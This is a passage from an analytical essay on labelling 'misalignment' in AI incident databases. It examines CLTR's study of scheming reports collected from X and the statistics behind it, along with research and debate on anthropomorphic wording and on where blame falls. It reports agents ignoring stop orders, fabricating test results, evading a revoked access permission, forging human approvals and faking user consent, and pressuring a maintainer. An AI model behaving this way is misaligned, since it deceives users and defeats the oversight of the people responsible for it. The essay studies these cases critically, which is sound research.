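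Nobody has tested this argument by adding a label to a database and seeing how reporting changed. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) come closest in *Scheming in the wild*, because they built a whole collection around the category. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, and the UK government's AI Security Institute funded the project. Their term "scheming-related" covers scheming, misalignment without concealment, and concealment without misalignment. They studied how to detect such behaviour, so applying their results to cause labels in other databases is an inference.

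### Where these cases go without a label

The OECD's monitor has no field for causes, and its entries suggest how misalignment can be underreported without one. Its entry on the CLTR study, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), covers nearly 700 cases. Another entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), covers more than 300 that CLTR counted in July. About a thousand reported cases therefore appear as two entries. The summary of the July cases mentions misalignment, but the tags are "Safety" and "Robustness & digital security", and the machine-written rationale focuses on cyberattacks. An analyst who filtered by tag would take this for a security problem, and one who counted entries would greatly underestimate the number of cases.

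Security specialists have begun to track agents too. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026) is a live dashboard on a website that follows cyberattacks. It charts incidents by company, agent, technique and initial access (how an intruder first got in). These categories are useful for defending a network, but none of them covers what the agent was working towards, so only the word "rogue" in the title indicates a cause.

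IST's loss-of-control scale, by contrast, allowed it to compare incidents that Hugging Face and OpenAI, Anthropic, and the UK AI Security Institute had reported separately, and to ask the developers questions. Supporters of a misalignment label hope for much the same result. But these incidents were already famous, and IST needed no database to find them. Publicity can also change a product without any label. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention an incident that people first reported on X and that forced Replit, a coding platform, to update its agent.

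### How CLTR found its cases

People who use coding agents often post screenshots on the social network X when something goes wrong, and CLTR's researchers collected those posts. A post qualified if it mentioned AI, contained a word associated with scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The keywords included technical terms such as "reward hacking" as well as "glitch", "skynet" and "yikes". Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 the search returned 3,391,950 posts.

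A cheap language model, told to keep anything borderline, cut these posts to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model made by Anthropic, then read each remaining post with its images and scored it from 0 to 9 for how strong and credible its evidence of scheming-related behaviour was. To get a 5, a post had to show a transcript or screenshot in which an innocent explanation looked less likely than a scheming-related one. In total, 895 posts scored 5 or more.

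Many of the 895 posts described the same events. For example, 112 were about one agent that deleted emails from a user's inbox after she had told it to stop. Software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. After a closer review of groups with three or more posts, 698 unique incidents remained.

That number is slightly too high, because the review introduced errors. The researchers split five posts about Replit into five incidents. By their own description, two of the posts are about the deletion of one production database, two are about the wiping of one codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of several agents' actions. The database deletion also looks like the one that *Fortune* covered in July 2025, before the collection period began. A few extra entries make little difference to a total of 698, but most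 groups held only one or two posts, and nobody reviewed those by hand.

A more obvious worry is that people fake screenshots, since anyone can edit the text of a chat page in a browser and capture the result. Under the scoring instructions, the model should reject jokes, advertising and role play about machine sentience, mark down implausible evidence, and choose the lower score when in doubt. This should catch careless fakes but not competent ones, since the model receives only the post, and the researchers looked into the background of only some cases. They compare their data with Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. No single report is certain, but a cluster of them can justify an investigation. Links to shared chats are better evidence because users cannot alter them, but agents often work outside chat windows, where screenshots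 are the only evidence.

Genuine screenshots can mislead as well. In several of the study's examples, the evidence of motive is the model's confession. One coding agent had made up results to make a bug look fixed, and explained that it did so "so you'd stop being angry". Language models readily agree with a user who accuses them of something, so such a confession is weak evidence of what drove the behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues similarly warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process behind its actions. They put more trust in cases where the actions are sufficient evidence on their own. In one of these, an operator revoked an agent's access to the chat service Discord, and the agent kept posting through another agent's account.

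### Errors that look like intent

Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that telling scheming from malfunction is perhaps the most fundamental difficulty in interpreting their data. They instruct the scoring model to treat unclear cases as mundane errors.

The 698 incidents still seem to include some mundane errors. In one, a script removed about ten times as many bookmarks as intended. In another, Claude deleted a Downloads folder because it had not checked for symlinks, which are shortcuts to files stored elsewhere. In a third, Google's coding tool Antigravity misread a request to clear a cache and wiped a whole drive, including years of photographs. Unless the logs show something more, all three are malfunctions, and counting them as misalignment is overclaiming.

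CLTR's researchers concede that limited capability might explain their more damaging cases better than misalignment, including the deleted databases, a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, and an agent that a stranger talked into transferring about $270,000 in cryptocurrency. This is awkward for supporters of the label, because misalignment is hardest to demonstrate in the incidents that did the most harm and would most interest a regulator.

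The highest-scoring case has better evidence. An agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, and a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name, apparently to get the code accepted. Its owner later released the agent's standing instructions, which did not explicitly call for such an attack. Outsiders could therefore check whether the behaviour came from a bad instruction, which they usually cannot do.

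Sify, an Indian news site, rejects the study's vocabulary and argues that no AI is scheming, cheating or lying. This objection is stronger against "scheming", which implies concealment for a purpose, than against "misalignment". An agent that finds another way to delete files after being blocked is working towards something its user did not want, whether or not it has a mind. But the study's loose use of terms leaves it open to criticism. A chart of the 698 cases labels them "AI misalignment incidents", although the study's definition also includes concealment without misalignment. The scoring model rated misalignment and concealment separately, but the headline total combines them, so it is unclear how many cases meet the full definition of scheming.

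### How far the total depends on the cut-off

Nearly three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted.

| Lowest score counted | Incidents | Share of the 698 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 698 | 100% |
| 6 | 182 | 26% |
| 7 | 30 | 4% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.1% |

The 516 lowest-scoring cases are not necessarily all doubtful, because the scoring rules give a 5 for partial evidence, credibility concerns or fairly minor behaviour. A well-documented lie about saving a file could therefore get the same score as a dramatic story backed by a partial screenshot. Raising the cut-off to 6 removes both. At 7, the evidence should be strong enough to concern a sceptical expert.

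The right cut-off depends on the purpose. An engineer looking for new kinds of failure might want all 698 cases, because checking a false lead takes only an afternoon. A legislator who wants to know how many well-evidenced, serious cases turned up in those five months would do better with the 30. According to CLTR's instructions, scores of 7 to 9, taken together over time, should be a reliable indicator of trends, yet its published growth figures use the cut-off of 5. If the 30 strongest cases were spread over the period like the rest, there would be about 3 in the first month and 14 in the last, which is too few to support a precise growth rate.

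### Whether labellers agree

Before scoring the full set, the researchers tested the labelling on 52 posts that they had chosen themselves. Some contained examples of the behaviours they were looking for, and others had matched the search terms but contained no such evidence. Two experts scored each post with the same rules that the models would use. The researchers then measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

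κ = 1 − (Σ wO) / (Σ wE), where w = (i − j)².

Here i and j are the scores that two raters give the same post, O is how often each pair of scores occurs, and E is how often it would occur by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the formula squares the difference between the scores, a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

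The two experts agreed with each other at 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the nine models tested, agreeing at 0.77 with the experts' consensus, which for most posts was the average of their two scores. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the model exceeded human agreement, but the two figures are not quite comparable. An average of two people's scores contains less random error than one person's score, so it is easier to agree with. If any two experts agree at 0.70 and use the scale in the same way, the variance of their average is (1 + 0.70)/2, or 0.85 times that of one expert's scores. A third expert should then agree with that average at about 2 × 0.70/(1 + 0.85), or 0.76. The model therefore did about as well as a third expert would have, which is still a good result.

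Kappa is also a poor measure of whether raters agree on which posts to count. The formula barely penalises a disagreement between a 4 and a 5, but only a 5 puts the post in the count. Two raters could therefore score well on kappa and still disagree about a large share of the borderline cases, and most of the 698 incidents are borderline.

This problem is worse because the cases are rare. Only about 1 in 205 screened posts scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to just 1 in 500 of the other 182,525 posts, that would produce about 365 false entries, equal to about two fifths of the 895. That error rate is invented, and many of the rejected posts were probably so far off the subject that no model would make that mistake. But a test on 52 hand-picked posts could not detect an error rate that low, so it does not show how many of the 895 are wrong.

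Raters can also agree and all be wrong, particularly when they see the same incomplete screenshot. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an automated detector that appeared to catch OpenAI's o1 model scheming but had scored an empty file as a covert violation. The researchers found the false positive so convincing that they nearly built further work on it. They had the test files and could trace the error, which a person labelling a stranger's screenshot usually cannot do.

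MIT ran a smaller test on proper incident reports for its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), in which two reviewers and eight language models classified the same 10 incidents from AIID. The reviewers' agreement with each other, measured by weighted kappa, was only 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU AI Act. On the risk levels, four of the models agreed with the reviewers' consensus less than chance would predict. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human level on every classification. But they had tuned the instructions on the same 10 incidents, so they plan to check the result on others.

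MIT separates misalignment from lack of capability at the subdomain level. At that level, the models that fell short of the two reviewers' agreement did so by about one incident in ten. This may not show how well the models label misalignment, because the pilot may not have included any misalignment cases. Only 2 of the 10 incidents came from domain 7, which contains the misalignment subdomain, 7.1. In the batch of labels on AIID, 253 of the 261 incidents in that domain concern lack of capability or robustness. Two incidents drawn at random from those 261 would both be of that kind about 94 per cent of the time.

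The pilot also confirms that each incident gets only one domain, because MIT makes its models choose a single category in each taxonomy. This rule would make even a perfectly consistent classifier underclaim when two categories are correct. MIT is considering relevance scores for every category instead, and it plans to relabel the whole AIID collection with a newer model.

### Whether the behaviour is becoming more common

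Incidents in the CLTR study rose from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, from 31,159 to 53,449, and negative posts about AI in general rose by a factor of 1.3. Greater interest in the subject therefore cannot easily explain the whole increase. In a statistical model of the daily counts, incidents grew by about 47 per cent a month, or roughly 27 per cent after adjusting for the volume of scheming-related and negative posts.

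The search terms' bias towards alarming stories matters less for the change over time than for the total. The same list covered the whole period, so the bias should affect the first and last months in much the same way, unless users' habits changed.

The growing use of agents is a more serious problem. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, came out in November 2025, after the collection period had started, and several new coding models followed. If people ran five times as many agent sessions and the same share went wrong, incidents would rise fivefold with no change in the models' behaviour. CLTR cannot rule this out without the total number of sessions, which it does not have. It acknowledges this, and adds that users may also have changed what they report. The rise is still useful to know about, because five times as many incidents means more deleted files whatever the cause, but CLTR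 cannot conclude from it that models have become more inclined to misbehave.

Later counts make the trend look less steep. CLTR set up a continuing Loss of Control Observatory in February 2026. Its 28 August update, as reported in the Chinese news site Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), gives 158 incidents for June and 306 for July. These counts can be compared with the earlier figures as daily averages.

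| Period | Incidents a day |
|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 10.0 |
| Peak in March 2026 | 10.5 |
| June 2026 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 11.3 |

The count nearly doubled in July, but it rose from a low month and only returned to about its March level. If growth of 47 per cent a month had continued, July would have had around 60 incidents a day. Because the count halved and then doubled within a few months, it probably reflects product launches and discussion on X as well as how the systems behaved.

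The update also describes some cases that are harder to attribute to clumsiness. Agents inserted fake user messages to simulate consent, imitated a user's writing style to invent an instruction to delete a source code folder, and forged an approval that only a human was allowed to give. Even these cases are not conclusive, because language models work by continuing text, and one that continues past the end of its own turn may write the user's next message by mistake. A screenshot of that mistake would look the same as one of a model inventing permission to continue its task.

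### What the established databases miss

Shaffer Shane and colleagues list among their main findings that conventional databases systematically under-represent scheming incidents. Their direct evidence is thin. They write that AIID "captured only a small fraction" of the incidents they had found, but do not give the fraction or explain how they matched the two collections. Most of their case is that databases relying on the press will favour novel, emotive stories with measurable harm, and a coding agent lying about running a test is seldom that kind of story.

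MIT labelled 988 AIID incidents, at most 8 of them as misalignment. Atherton counted 148 additions of all kinds to AIID between May and July 2026, while CLTR's observatory recorded 464 incidents in June and July alone. Even if all 148 additions had been among those 464 incidents, AIID would have included less than a third of them.

But AIID requires an alleged harm or near harm, whereas CLTR also includes behaviour with no adverse consequences, which scores zero on its harm scale. Some of the missing cases therefore don't belong in AIID. If an agent edits a file without permission and harms nobody, the case may be valuable evidence about misalignment without being an AI incident.

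The gap also has less to do with labels than CLTR's finding might suggest. A misalignment label on AIID would help researchers find existing cases, such as Incident 1604, but it would not add a screenshot that no journalist had written about. CLTR found its cases by searching a different source, but it first had to decide what to search for. The best argument for having the category is that a definition of misalignment gives people something to look for, even if labelling existing records recovers few cases.

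CLTR thinks its own counts are too low as well. According to the British newspaper Eastern Eye, software developers using AI at work posted most of the cases recorded in 2026. A case is recorded only if someone notices the behaviour, recognises that it matters and is free to post about it, and many employees are bound by confidentiality. Public posts reveal almost nothing about how AI companies use their own models internally. An earlier LessWrong post, *We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, proposed monitoring this internal use as well as use by customers.

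That monitoring may already have found far more incidents than the public has seen. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and others were reviewing tens of thousands of agent incidents, most with no known harm. The observatory's total in early August was 1,664. The companies may be using a much broader definition of an incident, so the two numbers do not give a rate of underreporting.

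The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the observatory has called on AI companies to monitor and disclose serious loss-of-control incidents. The observatory could make that demand because it had its own count. If a general database had recorded the same screenshots as several hundred unrelated malfunctions, anyone asking a developer about misalignment would first have had to find them.

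## The case that misalignment labels feed hype and shift blame

The count that CLTR used to press AI companies for disclosure also led to headlines about chatbots scheming against their users. Critics say that words like "misaligned" and "scheming" make a system sound more capable and more like a person than it is, which alarms the public and makes the company selling it look impressive. They also say that such words shift blame to the system and obscure the role of the people who trained, tested and released it. Writers often make both complaints together, but either could be true without the other, since a label might exaggerate what a system can do and readers might still blame its maker.

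### Whether the label overstates what the system is

Williams and Tobin-Miyaji make the first complaint in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (2026), written on behalf of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group. They object to headlines such as "AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself", because a language model calculates which words are likely to come next and, in their view, cannot intend anything. They argue that developers play up their products' autonomy to protect revenue and that journalists repeat the wording. They would replace "the chatbot changed its mind" with "the chatbot produced inconsistent outputs".

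Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) gives similar advice to people who draft laws. It recommends verbs such as "classify", "rank" and "optimize", and reserving "decide" for people and institutions. For example, a contract that asks for a system able to "see an apple" is less useful than one that specifies the image conditions and the error tolerance.

Neither piece discusses incident databases, but an editor could apply the Brookings rule to cause labels. "Scheming" fails the rule, while "misalignment" does better because an editor can explain it with an approved verb, as in "the agent optimised for a passing test when its developer wanted working code". That sentence describes reward hacking, which MIT's subdomain 7.1 includes, without claiming anything about what the agent felt. Brookings also uses "misalignment" for a gap between what a policy intends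 and what engineers build, so the word need not suggest a mind. The title of 7.1, which describes AI "pursuing its own goals", is much closer to what the critics object to, and many tracker users will presumably read the title without the definition.

The part of the complaint about exaggerated capability has held up poorly. In January, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji wrote that the evidence did not support the industry's claims about agents, citing a report that 95 per cent of business pilots had brought no return. By August, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that an agent it was testing had tried to put malicious code into an open-source project. Ahmed (2026) reports in *‘Going rogue’*, a column for *Fortune*, that the agent also created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving the code. An agent needs considerable competence to do this, though it does not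 need to be conscious.

The claims that the misalignment label flatters developers and that developers avoid it could both be true, despite the apparent conflict, if they apply to different audiences. An investor may take "our model broke out of its test environment" as a sign of power, while a plaintiff's lawyer may take it as a sign of negligence. A company would then want to use the word "misalignment" in a research paper about a laboratory scenario and avoid it in a report about an injured customer.

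### The comparison with ape-language research

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues make a more technical version of the complaint in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They worked at the AI Security Institute, which reported the fake identities a year later. The paper compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. In the most famous anecdote from that research, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings.

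The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was a repetitive 16-sign request for an orange. The evidence fitted a more mundane explanation, that the animals signed more or less at random until they got what they wanted.

Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research makes similar mistakes. It relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in language that implies beliefs and desires. One of their examples is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, and lied to him about being blind. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. Another example is a study of models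 cheating at chess that included unexpected moves in its definition of hacking. The study's reason was that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also have been playing badly.

Their best suggestion is to change the cover story. Suppose a model wavers between instructions to finish a task at all costs and instructions to shut itself down. Researchers may report that it resists shutdown. If the instructions concerned which of two desserts to recommend, the same wavering would worry nobody. A labeller can similarly ask whether the behaviour in an incident would look goal-directed if the outcome were harmless.

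The critique applies only partly to databases. Many of the experiments that Summerfield and colleagues discuss used fictional scenarios that pushed a model towards bad behaviour, but no one writes such a scenario when an ordinary customer's agent deletes a folder. However, an experimenter can run a control condition, while a database editor usually has a single account of an event and cannot repeat it. The editor is closer to the trainer who saw Washoe sign "water bird" than to Terrace, who could study recordings. Summerfield and colleagues also state that they do not dismiss the possibility of scheming, and that they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

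In *The Ghost in the Grammar* (Costa, 2026), the philosopher Mariana Lins Costa argues that engineers built an assumption of agency into the term "agentic" when they applied it to a certain software arrangement, and then "discovered" agency in their results. Databases run a similar risk if a labeller chooses 7.1 because a news report called the system an agent. But Costa's argument cannot show that any particular label is wrong. A system that keeps trying new routes to a forbidden file behaves differently from one that stops at the first error message, whatever engineers call them.

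### Whether failures look goal-directed at all

If most AI failures were random, a label for misdirected goals would seldom be correct. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this in research for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They generally gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is high when the model goes wrong in the same way every time, and variance is high when its answers are scattered. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake in every run, to 1, where its mistakes have no consistent direction.

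Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. They predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like an industrial accident and is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

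Their coding measure shows what the figure does and does not capture. Take a single software test that an agent fails in a share p of its runs, and score a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The average squared error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is therefore

p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p.

High error-incoherence is compatible with every recorded incident being goal-directed, because the measure compares many runs and a database entry describes only one. By the same arithmetic, an agent that works around an explicit prohibition in one run out of ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9, which might suggest that it has no goal. But in that one run it may have tried several routes past the block, found one and edited the log afterwards.

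RobertM (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, also objects that Anthropic's paper switches between its technical definition of "incoherence" and the ordinary English one. He adds that its conclusions about future alignment would not follow even if the results had pointed the other way. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, also on LessWrong, objects that the results fit an explanation unrelated to the models tested. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single figure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

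A commenter on RobertM's post asked how agents could be getting less coherent when the industry measures progress by how long they stay coherent. Both can be true because error-incoherence describes only the errors that remain. An agent can finish far longer tasks than its predecessor and still fail in a more scattered way on the few it gets wrong.

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the data but rejects their use in governance. She points out that the method needs a known right answer, so it cannot detect a model whose outputs drift steadily away from reality when nobody knows the right answer. She has a commercial interest, as the founder of a company with a method for detecting such drift, but Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. They also believe the training objectives for their tasks were not badly specified. They worry that where objectives are badly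 specified, consistent error in the wrong direction would come to dominate as models improve.

The paper therefore gives labellers a reason to be careful with a single strange failure, but little reason to abandon the category. It concludes that reward hacking and badly specified goals deserve relatively more research, and OpenAI named reward hacking among the patterns behind the Hugging Face break-in. The method could also help check individual incidents, though usually only developers can do this. If an agent deletes a customer's tests, the developer could run the task another 30 times. Deletion in 28 of those runs would be good evidence of a trained tendency, but if it happened only once, the result would be inconclusive and the developer would have to read the log.

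### Whether the label excuses the developer

The neuroscientist Anil Seth objects to the phrase "going rogue" because he thinks it makes AI harder to control. Ahmed quotes him as saying that Anthropic's agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Ahmed calls the language convenient for AI companies, since the public will hold people less responsible if it believes that agents act autonomously. He borrows the phrase "accountability laundering" from the researcher Kate Crawford, who describes a shell game in which designer, deployer, business client and user can each blame another. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji think the language gives companies a way to distance themselves legally and ethically from the harm their products cause.

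Seth's description fits part of the Anthropic case, because the prompts told the models to attack what was supposed to be a simulated network. It fits the fake identities much less well, since the AI Security Institute said the behaviour had appeared "without specific prompting". Where Seth is right about the facts, a misalignment label would be inaccurate, which is a reason to check the instructions before choosing the label. This doesn't settle how an accurate label affects blame.

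People can still be responsible for harm when a model pursued a goal that led to it. Anthropic, in a passage Costa quotes, compares such a model to a trusted employee who starts to work against the company's objectives. An employer often has to answer for harm that an employee does in the course of the job, and may also have hired carelessly or ignored warnings. A developer has even less excuse, because it also trained the model. The model's goal would clear everyone of responsibility only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented the behaviour. That looks false in the Hugging Face case, where people had switched off safeguards and nobody was watching in real time.

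Supporters of the label can also argue that misalignment points to the developer, because it is a product of training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a founding paper of the field, describes harmful behaviour that may emerge "when we specify the wrong objective function" or are careless about the learning process. Here, "we" means the people who build the system. Costa also quotes a newer definition, in which misalignment is a conflict between "internal goals pursued by the model" and those its deployer intended. This definition doesn't mention the people who trained the model. Both definitions could cover the same event, so the critics have a fair point about wording, even though the concept itself doesn't absolve anyone of responsibility.

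Ramakrishnan found that developers do not seem to have tried this excuse in court. They may be more willing to use it in press statements, because they won't be cross-examined on them.

### The dispute over "accident"

AI safety researchers had a similar argument about the milder word "accident." In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) expects catastrophes that could threaten humanity's survival to come mostly from reckless deployment under competitive pressure. He objects mainly to having "accident" and "misuse" as the only choices for describing them. He argues that calling such a catastrophe an accident absolves people who should have known better, while calling it misuse wrongly suggests that they wanted it to happen.

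Several people who replied did not think "accident" excused anyone. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought Krueger's preferred word, "structural", sounded more like a way of saying that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, noted that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. But Olivier Coutu replied that road safety specialists are giving up the word because it suggests that nobody is at fault. Byrnes eventually conceded that the word's connotations might vary by region or profession.

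Shah conceded that "accident" does convey a lack of blame outside the deployment of a product. The word seems to give a company little protection when readers already know who made the product and what the maker should have done. This suggests that a misalignment label would excuse a developer less in an entry that names the company and describes the missing safeguards than in a chart with a bar marked "AI", the kind of chart that MIT's entity field makes easy to produce.

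A more accusing label might not help either. When someone proposed "recklessness", Rob Bensinger replied that researchers who did not feel reckless at work would assume the warning was about somebody else. He preferred to focus on the AI system's properties. An editor who has only press reports would also have trouble applying "reckless", because it is a finding about what people knew and ignored.

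Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, questions whether misalignment and misuse are separate categories. She imagines a businessman, Bob, who uses an AI system that gives him a great business at the expense of future resources he does not care about. The system's misaligned values also benefit, and everyone else loses. The outcome required both Bob's misuse and the system's misalignment, so there is no good answer to which of the two caused it. Grace was thinking about the distant future, but the point also applies to a customer who gives an agent far too much access to save time. If the agent then does something nobody asked for, the customer and the company that sold it still deserve plenty of blame, even if the agent's training was also at fault.

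### What experiments show about blame and perceived risk

How people react to a word is an empirical question. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people recruited online in the UK and the US to read short stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, then rate each party's blame from 0 to 100. In one study, with about 160 participants, the story included only a user and an AI. A later study of about the same size added the developer.

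| What the AI does | AI's blame, no developer in story | User's blame, no developer in story | AI's blame, developer in story | Developer's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the user's order to hack accounts | 47 | 87 | 49 | 78 |
| Chooses hacking after the user asks for money | 74 | 50 | 68 | 82 |
| Chooses both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 | not tested | not tested |

The AI received much more blame, and the user much less, when the AI chose the crime than when the user ordered it. The difference in blame between the two was large when the user gave the order (a standardised effect of 0.96) and moderate when the AI chose the means (0.48). Much of that change is reasonable, because a person who asks for money has done less wrong than one who orders a theft.

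The story in the last row, where the AI develops a desire for power and decides for itself to get money, comes closest to a misalignment label. People blamed the AI no more, and the user no less, than when the AI had merely chosen a criminal way of carrying out a harmless request.

Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions of the second study, and the small rise from 78 to 82 was not statistically significant. This is the best evidence against the complaint that autonomy excuses developers, but the two versions differed in more than the AI's choice. In the first, the developer had found the danger in testing and released the product anyway, while in the second it had skipped the tests and the user had left the system unsupervised. A change in the developer's fault could have hidden an effect of the AI's autonomy. Participants also read about what the developer had done wrong,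 which a one-word label would leave out.

Another of the studies gives the critics more support. Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that made the plan and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. In the story where the AI chose the hacking, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28 even though the user had done the same thing, apparently because there was more machinery to blame. Carro and Lagnado also cite a 2024 study by Joo, which found that people who perceive a mind in an AI blame it more and hold the human less accountable. Neither result concerns developers, so applying them to AI companies requires a further inference.

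Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, varied the wording of texts about AI but kept the facts the same. Their 815 participants, all living in the United States, answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages. Some read about language models and others about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. Half of these texts used human-like language. One version said that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group of 97 read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI.

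When results for the two technologies were combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of human-like wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The outcomes included people's views on who is responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, and whether safety testing works. Two earlier studies cited by Hou and colleagues also found no overall effect of human-like or trust-related wording on how people judged AI products.

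The results for language models alone are less reassuring. Human-like wording seemed to have little or no effect on how much responsibility people assigned to developers, but the evidence was inconclusive on the AI's own responsibility and on loss of control, two of the outcomes most relevant to a misalignment label. The experiment also measured only the immediate effect of one reading, and years of reading such headlines might have a larger effect.

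People who read the articles about catastrophe became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views of AI's effect on society had changed than if they had not, and 37 times more likely if confidence in safety testing had changed. For views of developers' responsibility, the data were 3.3 times more likely if there had been no change. These readers were not compared with a group that read something else, so the result is weaker than a controlled test, but it is consistent with people becoming more alarmed about AI without holding its developers any less responsible.

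None of these experiments tested incident-database labels, and apparently no other published experiment has. A misalignment label is partly a choice of words and partly a claim about what went wrong. Word choice barely mattered in Hou's main comparison, but the catastrophe articles suggest that claims can matter a lot. A fair guess is that the label raises perceived risk more than it lowers the developer's blame. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing people the same AIID entry with "misalignment", "malfunction" or no cause given, with and without the company's mistakes, and asking whom they blame.

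### How a count became a headline

CLTR found a nearly fivefold rise in reported incidents. Common Dreams, a progressive US news site, wrote in its coverage of the study that chatbots were "scheming" against users "nearly five times as often as they did in October".

The article's arithmetic is right, but it changed CLTR's claim in two ways. It treated CLTR's "scheming-related" category as scheming, which is narrower, and it used "as often", which describes a rate, when CLTR had only counted reports. The article also described Google's Gemini as manipulating people "like a jealous partner", which attributes an emotion to the model on top of an already broad label.

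The same article reported that the acts were mostly "low-stakes". It also quoted Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen, who blamed corporations for marketing AI for tasks it is badly suited to and called for strong regulation. The article supports the complaint about hype but counts against the one about blame. It is only one article, from a site unfriendly to big business, and a technology magazine might have reported the same count differently.

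The number then returned to a database when the OECD monitor added an entry on the study. The entry's title refers to "Real-World Harm", although some of CLTR's cases had no adverse consequences. Anyone who cited that entry as independent confirmation of the headlines would be counting the same evidence twice.

Journalists would probably have used vivid language under any label. *AnthroScore* (2024) found that wording that treats AI as human is more common in news headlines about AI than in research paper abstracts. That comparison doesn't measure how much a milder label would have helped. "Agents exceed permissions five times as often" would have been duller than the version with "scheming", but it would still have presented a count as a rate.

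### Why incident counts are not rates

Public incident databases can't give rates because they have no denominator, such as the number of agent sessions. Their counts also depend on how hard people look for incidents, which is why Atherton warns against reading AIID's clusters as measures of frequency. Of the 25 entries on political influence in his summer roundup, 14 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people and is unlikely to account for more than half of the world's AI-assisted political manipulation.

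The date an entry is added can also differ from the date of the incident. One entry in the same roundup concerns a scam dated January 2020, while several notable agent cases from late July missed the cutoff and went into the next batch. A chart of entries by date added would therefore show a rise in agent incidents later than it happened.

Roughly, the number of entries in a category is

entries = events × share reported × share that editors find and add.

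Suppose 1,000 qualifying events happen every quarter, the press reports 50 of them, and editors add 10 of those to the database. Suppose the database then introduces a misalignment label, and editors start to search for cases that fit. They now add 30 of the 50. The number of events has not changed, but a journalist could truthfully write that recorded misalignment cases had tripled, and many readers would not notice the word "recorded".

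These figures are invented, but the same mechanism produced the Kosovo cluster. A misalignment label is useful mainly because it gives people something to look for, but that can itself produce an alarming trend. The rise would be most misleading just after a database introduced the label, when the story would also be newest to the press.

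## What developers disclose in practice, and what other industries show

At least two developers have published incidents that outsiders could list as deliberate misbehaviour, which we would not expect if misalignment labels deterred disclosure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a public catalogue of cases in which an AI agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. The catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, held 44 incidents in June 2026.

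### METR's catalogue and its two scales

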